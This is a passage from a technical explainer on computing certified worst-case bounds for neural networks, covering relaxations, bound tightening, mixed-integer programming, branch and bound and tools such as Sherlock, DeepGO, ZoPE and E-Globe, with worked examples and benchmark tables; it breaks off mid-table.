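and then f(z) ≤ m·z + b(m) throughout the range. For a ReLU between −2 and 2, the slope ½ gives b = 1, which is the top side of the triangle, and the slope 0 gives b = 2, which is the interval bound. Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives a lower line. Because the shift makes every slope sound, gradient descent can vary m freely. Several earlier methods for general functions had to prove each new line valid from scratch.

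The maximum lies either at an end of the range or where the curve has slope m. For tanh, the points with slope m satisfy tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m), so for m = 0.5 and a range from −2 to 2 the shift is about 0.27. If no formula gives these points, the method encloses the curve once between two piecewise linear functions, using a known limit on how steeply the curve can rise or fall to prove the enclosure. After that, it only has to check the ends of the segments. It also restricts m to the slopes found on the boundary of the curve's convex hull, since any line with a slope outside that range is worse than some line within it.

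Kern and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 100 images per network. With the LiSHT activation, an attack failed to find a counterexample for 95 images. Their method proved 86 images robust, compared with 9 for α-CROWN and 11 for a method with precomputed lines. For Mish, the three methods proved 66, 6 and 28. α-CROWN breaks some of these functions into elementary operations and relaxes each separately, which loosens the bounds. For GELU, where α-CROWN has a hand-written relaxation, the difference was small (75 against 70). On a sigmoid network both methods proved 33, and α-CROWN took about a third less time. Neither proved any images robust on a larger LiSHT network trained on CIFAR10. The optimiser lowers an upper bound on v*, but these counts show only how often that bound reached zero.

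### Tightening the ranges inside the network

An unnecessarily wide range for one inner neuron loosens every bound that depends on it. Bound tightening spends extra computation on these ranges before the final bound is computed. To see the effect, add one more neuron to the small network:

r = ReLU(y − 2.5).

This neuron's output r is the amount by which y exceeds the limit, and it is always zero because y never exceeds 2. Interval bounds only show that y is between 0 and 4, which puts the neuron's input between −2.5 and 1.5. The top side of its triangle is then r ≤ 1.5·y/4. The triangles of the first two neurons give y ≤ 3, so r ≤ 1.125.

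Suppose we first use linear programming to bound the new neuron's input. The triangles give 0 ≤ y ≤ 3, so the input lies between −2.5 and 0.5. The top side then becomes r ≤ y/6, and the bound falls to 0.5. With the exact range of y, the input never exceeds −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive.

| Source of the range | Range of y − 2.5 | Bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2.5 to 1.5 | 1.125 |
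| Linear programming | −2.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0 |

The general procedure runs from the first layer to the last. For each neuron, a solver minimises and then maximises the input z, subject to the limits on the network's inputs and the constraints that describe all earlier layers. The two results replace l and u and help tighten the bounds of later neurons. If triangles describe the earlier layers, each of these problems is a linear program. If the exact ReLU rule describes them, with a 0-or-1 variable for each unstable neuron, each problem is a MILP and the ranges are exact. A network with 300 neurons, like those of ACAS Xu, requires up to 600 such problems. A variant that needs less computation handles one layer at a time, using only the ranges of the previous layer.

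Sosnin and Tsay measured when this effort is worthwhile. They trained 100 networks, each with six layers of 10 neurons, to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising a forecast of the system. They then used a MILP to calculate how far each controlled system could move in a randomly chosen direction within four time steps, and limited each final calculation to an hour. The relaxation gap in the table compares the true optimum with the value found when the 0-or-1 variables may take fractional values.

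| Source of the ranges | Tightening time (s) | Solving time (s) | Solved out of 100 | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.03 | 996 | 76 | 2,217,424% |
| CROWN | 1.35 | 933 | 73 | 463,992% |
| One layer at a time | 1.65 | 809 | 76 | 66,960% |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 | 8,302% |
| Linear programs, triangles | 9.4 | 423 | 86 | 5,016% |
| Linear programs, four-part sums | 85 | 272 | 96 | 3,134% |
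| MILPs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 | 40% |

The solving times are averages over the problems that every method solved, so they leave out the hardest cases. For a single direction, the linear programs with four-part sums take the least total time, about 357 seconds compared with 1,132 for the MILPs. But enclosing a reachable set usually takes several directions, and the ranges can be reused because they don't depend on the direction. On these averages, using exact ranges takes less total time when there are four or more directions.

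The four-part sums refine the triangle by splitting the weighted sum z into parts and relating h to the parts as well as to the total. In the small network, two parts are enough to get the exact maximum. Since x1 is at most 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2, and adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2.

Tightening matters less for shallow networks. With a single layer of 60 neurons, every method solved all 100 problems, and the triangle version was fastest, taking about 47 seconds in total against 63 for plain intervals and 439 for MILPs. Tightening also helps less when the network isn't the main source of difficulty. Sosnin and Tsay computed the largest difference between each network's action and that of the controller it imitates, which requires encoding the controller's optimisation problem as well as the network. For the six-layer networks, exact ranges raised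 the number solved from 67 to 73 and cut the average solving time from 1,238 to 885 seconds.

### Linking neurons with each other

The ranges of the small network's first two neurons, −2 to 2, are already exact, so tightening the ranges cannot improve the triangle bound of 3. Over a given range, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains every possible pair (z, h). A convex relaxation that treats these pairs separately cannot give a tighter bound than 3, a limit known as the convex relaxation barrier. Splitting the sums gives a tighter bound in this network, but it still handles neurons one at a time. Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that involve several neurons at once.

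For the small network, a useful inequality has the form

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + d,

where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. To find d, we go through the four cases. The difference h1 + h2 − (z1 + z2)/2 equals x1 if both neurons are active, x2 if only the first is, −x2 if only the second is, and −x1 if neither is. It never exceeds 1, so d = 1 is valid and y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. Adding the two separate triangles gives the same inequality with d = 2.

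The number of possible inequalities grows quickly with the size of the group. If each of k neurons has a coefficient of +1, −1 or 0, and at least two are nonzero, there are 3^k − 2k − 1 combinations, or 4, 20 and 72 for groups of two, three and four. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, limit this number by linking only two or three neurons, all from one layer, and using ordinary lines for the rest. They choose the neurons by adapting a rule that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, because such rules are already designed to find the neurons whose relaxation loosens the bounds most. They then find the constant d much as above, by bounding each combination of active and inactive neurons and keeping the largest result. In their worked example, this raises the lower bound on an output from −0.15 to 0.1, which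 proves that the output is never negative.

They added the method to the verifier Marabou and ran it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a time limit of almost four hours per query. Their version applied the new inequalities once, before any splitting, and then used ordinary single-neuron bounds.

| Relaxation at the start | Queries solved | Average time per solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
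| Single-neuron | 202 | 751 |
| Two or three linked neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Nearly all neurons in linked groups | 94 | 4,622 |

The paper's text gives 156 solved queries for plain Marabou on one group of networks, but its results table gives 174, and only 174 fits the total of 202. The average times cover different sets of queries, so they are a rough guide at best.

Much of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. Plain Marabou was faster on many easy queries because the extra inequalities were unnecessary. Linking nearly all neurons usually took too long, but on one network that multiplies neuron outputs, it solved all 36 queries, while linking only some neurons solved 29. The best number of neurons to link depends on the network, but the method fixes the number in advance.

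### Quadratic constraints

The ReLU's kink is impossible to describe exactly with linear inequalities that must all hold together, but quadratic ones can do it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(z − h) ≥ 0.

For a ReLU with input z and output h, the constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z make h(z − h) at most zero. Adding the constraint h(z − h) ≥ 0 forces it to equal zero, so h is either 0 or z. Optimising under these constraints is as hard as the original problem. Semidefinite programming relaxes the problem by replacing each product of two variables with a new variable and requiring the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of true products is.

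In the small network, even a short hand proof with these constraints beats the triangles. Since h² = h·z for each neuron, adding the two equations and writing q for h1 − h2 gives

(y − x1)² + (q − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2, so y is at most x1 + √2, which is at most about 2.41. The violation bound is therefore about −0.09, which proves the network safe for the limit 2.5. This bound is still 0.41 too high, and the semidefinite relaxation cannot tighten it further as long as it describes each neuron separately.

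*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* reduces this remaining looseness by linking ReLU neurons in blocks. Neither h nor h − z can be negative, so the product of any two such quantities, from the same neuron or different ones, can't be negative. Imposing this on all neurons together would take too much computation, so the method limits the size of the blocks. It also tightens the neurons' ranges layer by layer and removes stable neurons from the problem.

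Tanh has no exact quadratic description. The paper instead derives nine inequalities that hold for inputs between −20 and 20. It fits candidate inequalities to sampled points on and off the curve, then proves each one valid over that range with a sum-of-squares certificate, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by building it from squares.

The paper compares output ranges on 100 random-weight networks for each of 27 size combinations. Replacing the nine inequalities with a standard quadratic description of tanh made the ranges 39 to 95 per cent wider. Among other reachability tools, NNV gave ranges 36 to 104 per cent wider than with the paper's method, and CORA gave ranges 10 to 36 per cent wider. With 16 neurons per layer, α-CROWN's ranges were about 8 per cent narrower on average, and up to 24.5 per cent narrower in networks with six hidden layers. With 64 neurons per layer,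 they were wider in every configuration, by up to 27 per cent.

The semidefinite method was much slower on large networks. On the largest, with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, it took 378 seconds, compared with 22 for α-CROWN and 0.12 for CORA. These times are not strictly comparable, because α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the other tools on a desktop computer. The extra time can be worthwhile when someone needs to know the size of a margin, or when a faster method's bound narrowly fails to show that the limit holds.

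### Doubly non-negative relaxations

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) imposes the product conditions on the whole network instead of on blocks. The matrix of products must then be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, which makes it "doubly non-negative". In the small network's relaxed solution that reaches 2.41, the variable standing for (h1 − z1)(h2 − z2) is about −0.21, although neither factor can be negative. Requiring non-negative entries rules out this solution and so lowers the bound. In the paper's drawing of the two relaxations for the same pair of neurons, the doubly non-negative set is strictly smaller.

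The paper reports that its bound matches the exact MILP optimum for 95 of 100 networks with random weights, each with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. In further tests with varied width and depth, the method found the optimum of its relaxation in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the configuration. When solved to its true optimum, the relaxation missed the exact answer in only two instances, so most of the failures came from the solver. The paper leaves open whether this accuracy holds for larger, trained networks.

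For n variables, the matrix has n² entries, and standard solvers become very slow as n grows. In one timing test, the standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each, or 121 in total, well below the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. To save time, Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, which leaves 2n unknowns. But this smaller problem is no longer convex, so their solver can stop at a local maximum of the relaxation, which may lie below v* and therefore cannot serve as an upper bound.

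The method therefore needs a certificate that the solution is globally optimal. A certificate consists of multipliers, one for each constraint, that make a certain matrix positive semidefinite. For many semidefinite problems, only one set of multipliers is possible, and checking it is quick. In the doubly non-negative problem, many sets are possible, and the one the solver returns may not certify the solution even when it is optimal. Zhang and colleagues search all the valid sets for one that does. Their search never certified a wrong solution, but it timed out on a correct bound in 0.075 per cent of queries. The search is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so for now the fast method can compute a candidate bound quickly, but guaranteeing it takes much longer.

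### Tightening by sampling

Finding the exact range of an inner neuron takes a lot of computation, but estimating it is easy. PT-LiRPA, proposed by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, runs the network on random inputs from the input set and records the smallest and largest value of z at each neuron. It then uses these values as l and u in a CROWN-style calculation. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, the family of methods that includes CROWN.

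A sampled range always lies inside the true range, so the resulting lines may fail for some inputs and the final bound is no longer certified. Sampling instead guarantees that, with probability ψ, at most a fraction 1 − R of the inputs go beyond the sampled limit. ψ and R determine the number of samples needed. For a single upper limit, the guarantee fails only if every sample misses the highest fraction 1 − R of values, which happens with probability Rⁿ for n samples. With R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, 4,603 samples are enough, whatever the size of the network.

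Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that this statement limits how many inputs break the bound, but not by how much. To estimate the possible error, they use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that infers the likely size of unseen extremes from the largest observed values. These estimates also hold only with a stated probability.

Adding the term 1000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.999) to the small network's output shows how PT-LiRPA can miss a violation. The term is zero except in a tiny corner of the square near (1, 1), where it rises steeply and lifts the output to 3. With the limit at 2.5, v* is now +0.5. The corner covers about one ten-millionth of the square, so 4,603 random inputs will almost certainly miss it. PT-LiRPA would then treat the new neuron as inactive, and even if it bounded the rest of the network perfectly, it would report a violation of −0.5. The statement about fractions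 would still be true, since far fewer than one input in a thousand breaks the bound. Extreme value theory would not help much either, because none of the samples would show the steep rise.

How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from. If they are distributed roughly like the samples, such a corner is a small risk. But an attacker, or a control system that keeps returning to the same state, can reach it far more often than random sampling suggests. The loss is also greater when the goal is a number rather than a safe-or-unsafe verdict, because v* is the score of the worst input, which random samples are most likely to miss.

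In return, PT-LiRPA can give much larger estimates of the disturbance a network tolerates. With at least 99 per cent confidence, its estimates were up to 3.31 times as large as those from PROVEN and up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, both earlier probabilistic methods. They were also up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, though part of that gain may reflect the weaker guarantee. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to proof, for problems on which exact verifiers run out of time.

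A method can use sampling and still guarantee its bounds. The quadratic inequalities for tanh are also first guessed from sampled points, but the verifier uses each one only after it has been proved. Marzari and colleagues describe other methods that use sampling to propose linear bounds for activation functions, then confirm them with a solver. An unlucky sample leads to a looser bound or a rejected candidate, but the final number is still a certified upper bound on v*.

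## How is the worst violation found exactly, or to a chosen tolerance?

The upper bound from a relaxation rarely equals the lower bound from running the network, so a method has to divide the problem into cases to close the gap. The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so a practical method must discard most of them without examining each one.

### What NP-hardness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that the yes-or-no question is NP-complete, so computing v* is NP-hard. A method that computed v* for every ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size would also yield a polynomial-time solution to every problem in NP, including many scheduling and logic problems for which decades of work have produced none. Few researchers expect such a method to exist.

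Accepting a small error doesn't remove the difficulty. A second way of turning the 3-SAT puzzle into a network, from *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, makes this easy to see. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input v between −1 and 1, with positive values standing for "true". The first layer computes ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). For each clause, a neuron in the second layer adds up the three values that match the clause's conditions. Now let the score be the smallest of these clause totals. If some assignment satisfies every clause, setting the inputs to 1 and −1 accordingly makes every total at least 1. If no assignment does, every input leaves some clause with a total of 0. The largest score is therefore either at least 1 or exactly 0, so an interval narrower than 1 that contains it would solve the puzzle. (The paper states that the puzzle has a solution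 exactly when its function cannot reach 0. That condition is too strong, because the function reaches 0 whenever a single assignment fails.)

These results concern the hardest networks of each size, so they don't predict how long a particular trained network will take to analyze. Analysis times can differ enormously between networks of the same size.

### The network as a mixed-integer program

A MILP solver can compute v* once the ReLU rule has been written as linear constraints. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output h, this takes one variable q that must be 0 or 1:

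h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·q and h ≤ z − l(1 − q).

If q = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h = z and the neuron is active. If q = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and the neuron is inactive. Stable neurons don't need a variable q.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The program maximises h1 + h2 over the square of permitted inputs, subject to

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2·q1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − q1)
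- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ 2·q2 and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − q2)

A solver usually starts by letting q1 and q2 take any value between 0 and 1. h1 can then be largest when its two upper limits are equal, which gives h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. This is the top side of the triangle relaxation, so the solver's first bound on y is 3.

Many versions of the encoding replace both u and −l with a single constant M. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) sets M to the larger of |l| and |u|. Dutta and colleagues describe M as a very large number that stands in for infinity, though they also give quick ways to estimate a smaller one. Any large enough M leads to the right final answer, but a larger M than necessary can make the starting bound much looser. With M = 100 in the small network, the relaxed limit becomes h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 50, and the first bound on y rises from 3 to 101. Tight neuron ranges save MILP solvers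 so much time because they make the starting bound tighter.

### Branch and bound on the small network

Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases, each with an upper bound on y, and records the highest output found so far by running the network. At each step, it splits the open case with the highest bound. It discards any case whose bound is no higher than the best output so far, because that case cannot contain a higher one.

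For the small network, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3 on y over the whole square. The relaxed problem reaches this value along the edge x1 = 1, for instance at (1, 0). The network itself outputs y = 2 at (1, 0), so the true maximum lies between 2 and 3.

The first split is on the sign of x1 + x2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero and only the second contributes, with h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. This is at most 2, so the case can be discarded. If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first neuron passes on its input exactly, and

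y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1,

which still reaches 3 at (1, 1). The split has not lowered the overall bound, because that bound is always the highest one among the open cases.

The remaining case then splits on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y = 2·x1. Otherwise only the first is active and y = x1 + x2. Neither formula exceeds 2, so the maximum is exactly 2.

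| Case | Bound on y | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | discarded |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3 | split |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | discarded |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | discarded |

The search never split the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, although the second neuron can be active or inactive there, because a single bound was enough to discard both possibilities. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a bound near the top of the search can discard an enormous number of combinations of active and inactive states in the same way.

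### What it costs to ask for a number

A yes-or-no verifier can use the same search but stop much earlier. If the limit is 3.5, the first bound of 3 already proves the network safe. The bounds at that point only place v* between −1.5 and −0.5, so an optimiser that has to report v* must continue until the gap closes.

| Limit on y | v* | Bounds computed for a verdict | Bounds computed for v* |
|---|---|---|---|
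| 1.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 5 |

With the limit at 1.5, the verifier stops as soon as it runs the network at (1, 0), because the output of 2 exceeds the limit. Reaching a verdict takes as much work as computing v* only when the limit is 2.5, which lies between the true maximum and the first bound. Changing the limit only shifts v*, so the optimiser does the same work for every limit. A looser tolerance can reduce that work. With a tolerance of 1, for example, the optimiser could stop after the first bound.

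### Sherlock: local ascent and a global check

The 2017 tool Sherlock tries to avoid most of this search by first climbing to a good output and then checking whether a better one exists. It repeats two steps:

1. In the local step, it computes the gradient at the current input, which shows how the output changes as each input changes. Around that input is a region in which the same neurons stay active, so the network is linear there. A linear program finds the best input in the region, and the step repeats until the output stops rising.
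2. In the global step, a MILP solver looks for any permitted input whose output is at least δ higher, where δ is the chosen tolerance. If it finds one, the local step restarts from there. If it proves that none exists, Sherlock returns the current output plus δ as a certified upper bound.

Suppose δ = 0.1 and the search on the small network starts at (0, 0.5), where only the first neuron is active and y = 0.5. In the surrounding region y = x1 + x2, so the linear program finds y = 2 at (1, 1). The solver then proves that no input gives 2.1 or more, and the search ends with the maximum known to lie between 2 and 2.1. If the search starts at (−0.5, 0) instead, both neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so local ascent alone would stop at y = 0. The global step lets the search continue by finding an input with an output of at least 0.1.

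Each global step either ends the search or raises the output by at least δ, so the search must end. The result is never more than δ above the true maximum. This guarantee depends entirely on the global check, and local ascent only reduces how often the slow solver has to run.

Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on random networks, with a time limit of 20 minutes each. They compared it with Reluplex, which they queried repeatedly with different limits until the range was narrow enough. For networks with five inputs and eight layers of ten neurons, the results depended heavily on how many weights were nonzero:

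| Share of nonzero weights | Solved by Sherlock, out of 100 | Solved by Reluplex, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 20% | 100 | 7 |
| 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 80% | 44 | 0 |
| 95% | 40 | 0 |

With 5 per cent of the weights nonzero, Sherlock took an average of 0.01 seconds. Reluplex did worse, even with a looser tolerance of 0.01 compared with Sherlock's 0.001. However, many of Reluplex's runs ended in a solver error instead of a timeout, and Sherlock had not solved eight of the 12 networks that Reluplex solved in the middle row. Neither tool solved any network with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons when half the weights were nonzero.

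Trained networks could be larger. For a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons, Sherlock computed a range of about −2.69 to 3.00 for the control signal. In a test on an image classifier, a 5-by-10 block of pixels could vary in a picture of the digit 5. The score for "5" stayed above 9.62 and no other score exceeded 5.71, so the correct digit led by at least 3.91. The smallest lead may be larger, because the two extremes need not occur for the same image.

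### DeepGO: bounds from the steepest slope

DeepGO, the 2018 tool from *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, only runs the network and uses a Lipschitz constant K, without analyzing individual neurons. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most K·d. Sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers also have Lipschitz constants, so the method isn't restricted to ReLU.

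With one input, each run of the network gives an upper bound everywhere else, in the form of two lines that rise from the sampled point with slope K. The lowest of these lines at each input form a sawtooth above the true curve. DeepGO runs the network below the highest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two lower ones. It stops when the highest tooth is within ε of the best output found. (The paper describes the mirror image of this procedure, which finds a minimum.)

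Fixing x2 = 0 in the small network gives y = 2·ReLU(x1), whose steepest slope is 2. The output is 0 at x1 = −1 and 2 at x1 = 1. With K = 3, lines of slope 3 and −3 from these two points meet at a height of 4. Running the network at x1 = 1/3, directly below that peak, gives y = 0.67 and lowers the highest peak to 2.33. After two more runs, the highest peak is about 2.06.

For several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches, so each value of x1 it tries requires a full search over x2, and so on. The running time depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of neurons, but it can grow very quickly as inputs are added. If each search took 20 runs, two inputs would need 400 runs and five inputs 3.2 million. An adaptive version reduces this by working first on whichever one-dimensional search looks most promising. In tests on handwritten digits, the method varied only eight pixels at a time.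 For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in the correct digit stayed between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent whatever values those pixels took, so the classification was safe.

The guarantee requires K to exceed the network's true steepest slope. A constant calculated from the weights meets this condition but can be far too large, which makes the teeth high and the search slow. In practice, DeepGO therefore estimates K as the steepest slope between neighbouring samples times a factor greater than 1. The paper argues that this estimate exceeds the true slope in the limit of infinitely many samples, but a real search stops after finitely many.

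In the one-input example, the steepest slope between neighbouring samples after the runs above is 2, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives K = 3 again. Suppose the network has a narrow spike between x1 = 0.400 and 0.402, where the output rises to 3. None of the sampled points lies in that interval, so DeepGO would compute the same outputs, the same K and the same upper bound of 2.06, which would be too low. With an estimated K, the result is a well-informed estimate rather than a certified bound.

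The DeepGO paper reports an average of about 5 seconds on six networks, 36 times faster than Sherlock. That ratio is unreliable because the Sherlock times came from Dutta and colleagues' paper and were measured on a different computer. The DeepGO team also trained new networks and used inputs from 0 to 10, while Dutta and colleagues used −1 to 1.

### Turning verifiers into optimisers

By 2020 there were many yes-or-no verifiers but few optimisers. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, showed how to convert the main kinds of verifier into optimisers. A MILP verifier needs only a new objective. A branch-and-bound verifier must keep searching after it finds a counterexample, and use the counterexample's score to discard other cases.

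Some verifiers compute the exact reachable set, which for a ReLU network is a union of polytopes if the input set is a polytope. Once they have this set, finding the worst violation can take less work than proving the network safe. To prove that every output satisfies ten linear limits, the verifier solves up to ten linear programs per polytope, but to maximise a single linear score it solves only one per polytope. Computing the polytopes is the hard part, because their number can grow exponentially.

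Strong and colleagues applied the idea to the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Their version, MarabouOpt, splits on neurons and solves a linear program for each case. The relaxation in their paper keeps h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the neuron's range but leaves out the top side of the triangle. On the small network, its first upper bound would be 4 instead of 3, but MarabouOpt would still find the maximum of 2 with the same two splits.

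They compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify, which tightens the neurons' ranges and then solves a MILP, and with a binary search that repeatedly calls the ordinary Marabou verifier. Each problem had a limit of two hours on one processor. Two of the four problem sets involved finding a largest output, as computing v* does. One of these used the ACAS Xu networks, and the other used networks that take a small camera image and estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The other two sets involved finding the smallest input disturbance that causes an error.

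| Problem set | Problems | MIPVerify | MarabouOpt | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 180 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Taxiway, largest output | 180 | 180 | 126 | 120 |
| ACAS Xu, smallest disturbance | 225 | 138 | 174 | 123 |
| MNIST, smallest disturbance | 200 | 61 | 14 | 29 |

The integrated search beat binary search on three of the four sets, but neither the integrated search nor MIPVerify was best on every set. Together, these two methods solved over 99 per cent of the problems that any method solved. A third of all the problems remained unsolved, although the largest network had only 800 ReLU neurons.

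Strong and colleagues also ran three gradient-based searches on the largest-output problems. These typically took less than a second and often came close to the true maximum, but fell well short on some problems. The exact answers were needed to tell which results were close.

### ZoPE: splitting the inputs

A network can have hundreds of neurons but only a few inputs. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits the input box instead of the neurons. It repeatedly takes the box with the worst bound and halves it along its longest side. It runs the network at the centre of each new box and pushes the whole box through the network as a zonotope, a set made of a centre point plus a list of directions, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. For every unstable neuron, the zonotope gains one more direction to cover the error of the relaxation.

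Zonotopes are convenient because a linear score aᵀy has a simple maximum over them. If c is the centre and g1, g2 and so on are the directions, the maximum is

aᵀc + |aᵀg1| + |aᵀg2| + …

This takes far less time than a linear program, so ZoPE can afford to bound a very large number of boxes loosely.

On the small network, the zonotope bound for the full square is 3. For the part of the square nearest the corner (1, 1), smaller boxes give the following bounds:

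| Side of the box at the corner | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.125 |

The bound approaches 2 but never reaches it. The second neuron switches on or off along the diagonal x1 = x2, which runs through the corner, so every box at that corner contains inputs on both sides of the diagonal. Splitting on the neuron cuts along the diagonal, and the search finishes at once. Splitting inputs can therefore reach any tolerance, but not always the exact value.

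ZoPE is well suited to the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. On the property that limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1500, it was about 25 times faster than the next best of three verifiers, with every tool restricted to one processor core. On three other properties it was only competitive, because it sometimes had to solve a linear program at each step. The 25-fold speedup thus depends on a linear score as well as few inputs. Two of the other tools normally run on several cores, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary use.

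In a second test, ZoPE maximised a linear function for 25 regions of a network with four inputs. It took 13.5 seconds in total with a tolerance of 0.0001. The comparison method divided the inputs into a grid and solved a MILP in each cell, which took 1,171 seconds with the best of four grids. Strong and colleagues expect ZoPE to scale poorly to many inputs. Halving every side of a box once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and more than a million for 20.

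### What replaced these tools

Sherlock, DeepGO, MarabouOpt and ZoPE are now mainly of historical interest, though their ideas are still used. For larger networks, the usual choice is branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors, which can handle many cases at once. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) describe a similar change in work on power grids in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Earlier methods reduced worst-case violations by solving a MILP at every training step, which was too slow for large networks, so the new method computes linear bounds during training instead.

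α,β-CROWN is the best-known verifier of this kind. It combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN, which accounts for the splits. Fixing a neuron as active or inactive makes its own behaviour exact, but it also excludes some inputs, and an ordinary backward pass ignores this.

Suppose the backward pass gives the bound 2·x1 + x2 for the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Over the full square, this bound reaches 3 at (1, 1), which is outside the case. Since x1 + x2 is never positive in this case, subtracting β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the bound, so it stays valid. With β = 1 the bound becomes x1, which is at most 1. This is the exact maximum of 2·x1 + x2 in this case, found without a linear program. β-CROWN attaches such a multiplier to every split neuron and improves all the multipliers by gradient descent. As with α-CROWN, stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound.

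### Binary search on the limit

Binary search can locate v* to any tolerance using a verifier that returns only yes or no. The search starts with an interval known to contain the largest output and checks whether any input produces an output above the midpoint. If the verifier finds such an input, the lower end rises to the midpoint or, better, to the output at that input. If it proves that none exists, the upper end drops to the midpoint.

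For the small network, the run at (0.9, 0) and the crude interval proof put the largest output between 1.8 and 4. The search then proceeds as follows:

| Limit tested | Answer | New interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | no input exceeds it | 1.8 to 2.9 |
| 2.35 | no input exceeds it | 1.8 to 2.35 |
| 2.075 | no input exceeds it | 1.8 to 2.075 |
| 1.9375 | some input exceeds it | 1.9375 to 2.075 |

Each query halves the interval, so 15 queries would reduce its width to below 0.0001. Queries with limits close to the true maximum are harder because they require tighter bounds. The queries also repeat work. With triangle relaxations, each of the first three needs the same two splits as the worked example above, while an optimiser makes those splits once. This repetition helps explain why the integrated search usually beat binary search in the tests on Marabou.

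A query that times out gives no answer, so neither end of the interval should move. To keep going, a search may still raise the lower end to the tested limit, as if the verifier had found a violation, and then test higher limits, which are easier to prove. The upper end stays certified because each of its values comes from a proof, but the lower end may no longer correspond to any input.

If the query at 2.075 timed out in the small network, a search following this rule would continue between 2.075 and 2.35, which doesn't include the true maximum of 2. The final upper end would be roughly the lowest limit that the verifier can prove in the time allowed, and the narrow interval wouldn't show how close that upper end is to v*. To report a valid gap, the search must separately record the highest output that the network has actually produced.

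### E-Globe: narrowing the gap from both sides

In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser that uses β-CROWN directly instead of calling a ready-made verifier. Their score f has the opposite sign to the violation score, so its smallest value is f* = −v*, and a network is safe if f* is at least zero. Running the network gives an upper bound on f*, and therefore a lower bound on v*. β-CROWN gives a certified lower bound on f*, and therefore a certified upper bound on v*.

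Li and colleagues' main contribution is a better search for bad inputs. They write each unstable neuron's input as z = p − q and its output as h = p, with p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0. The last condition forces p or q to be zero, so p is exactly ReLU(z). These constraints contain no 0-or-1 variables, and a general-purpose nonlinear solver can quickly find a local optimum. Any solution corresponds to a real input and its true output. In practice the solver allows p·q to be slightly above zero, but they say this changes the result by less than 0.00001. Running the network once on the input the solver returns gives the true output for that input.

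The solution also guides the splitting by showing which neurons are active at the worst input found so far. E-Globe favours splits that agree with this pattern because the true worst case is often nearby. When a split changes a neuron's state, the solver restarts from its previous solution, which made the solver two to five times faster in a representative example.

For ten MNIST images in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1, Li and colleagues measured how far the bounds were from the true f*:

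| Method | What it computes | Average distance from f* | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
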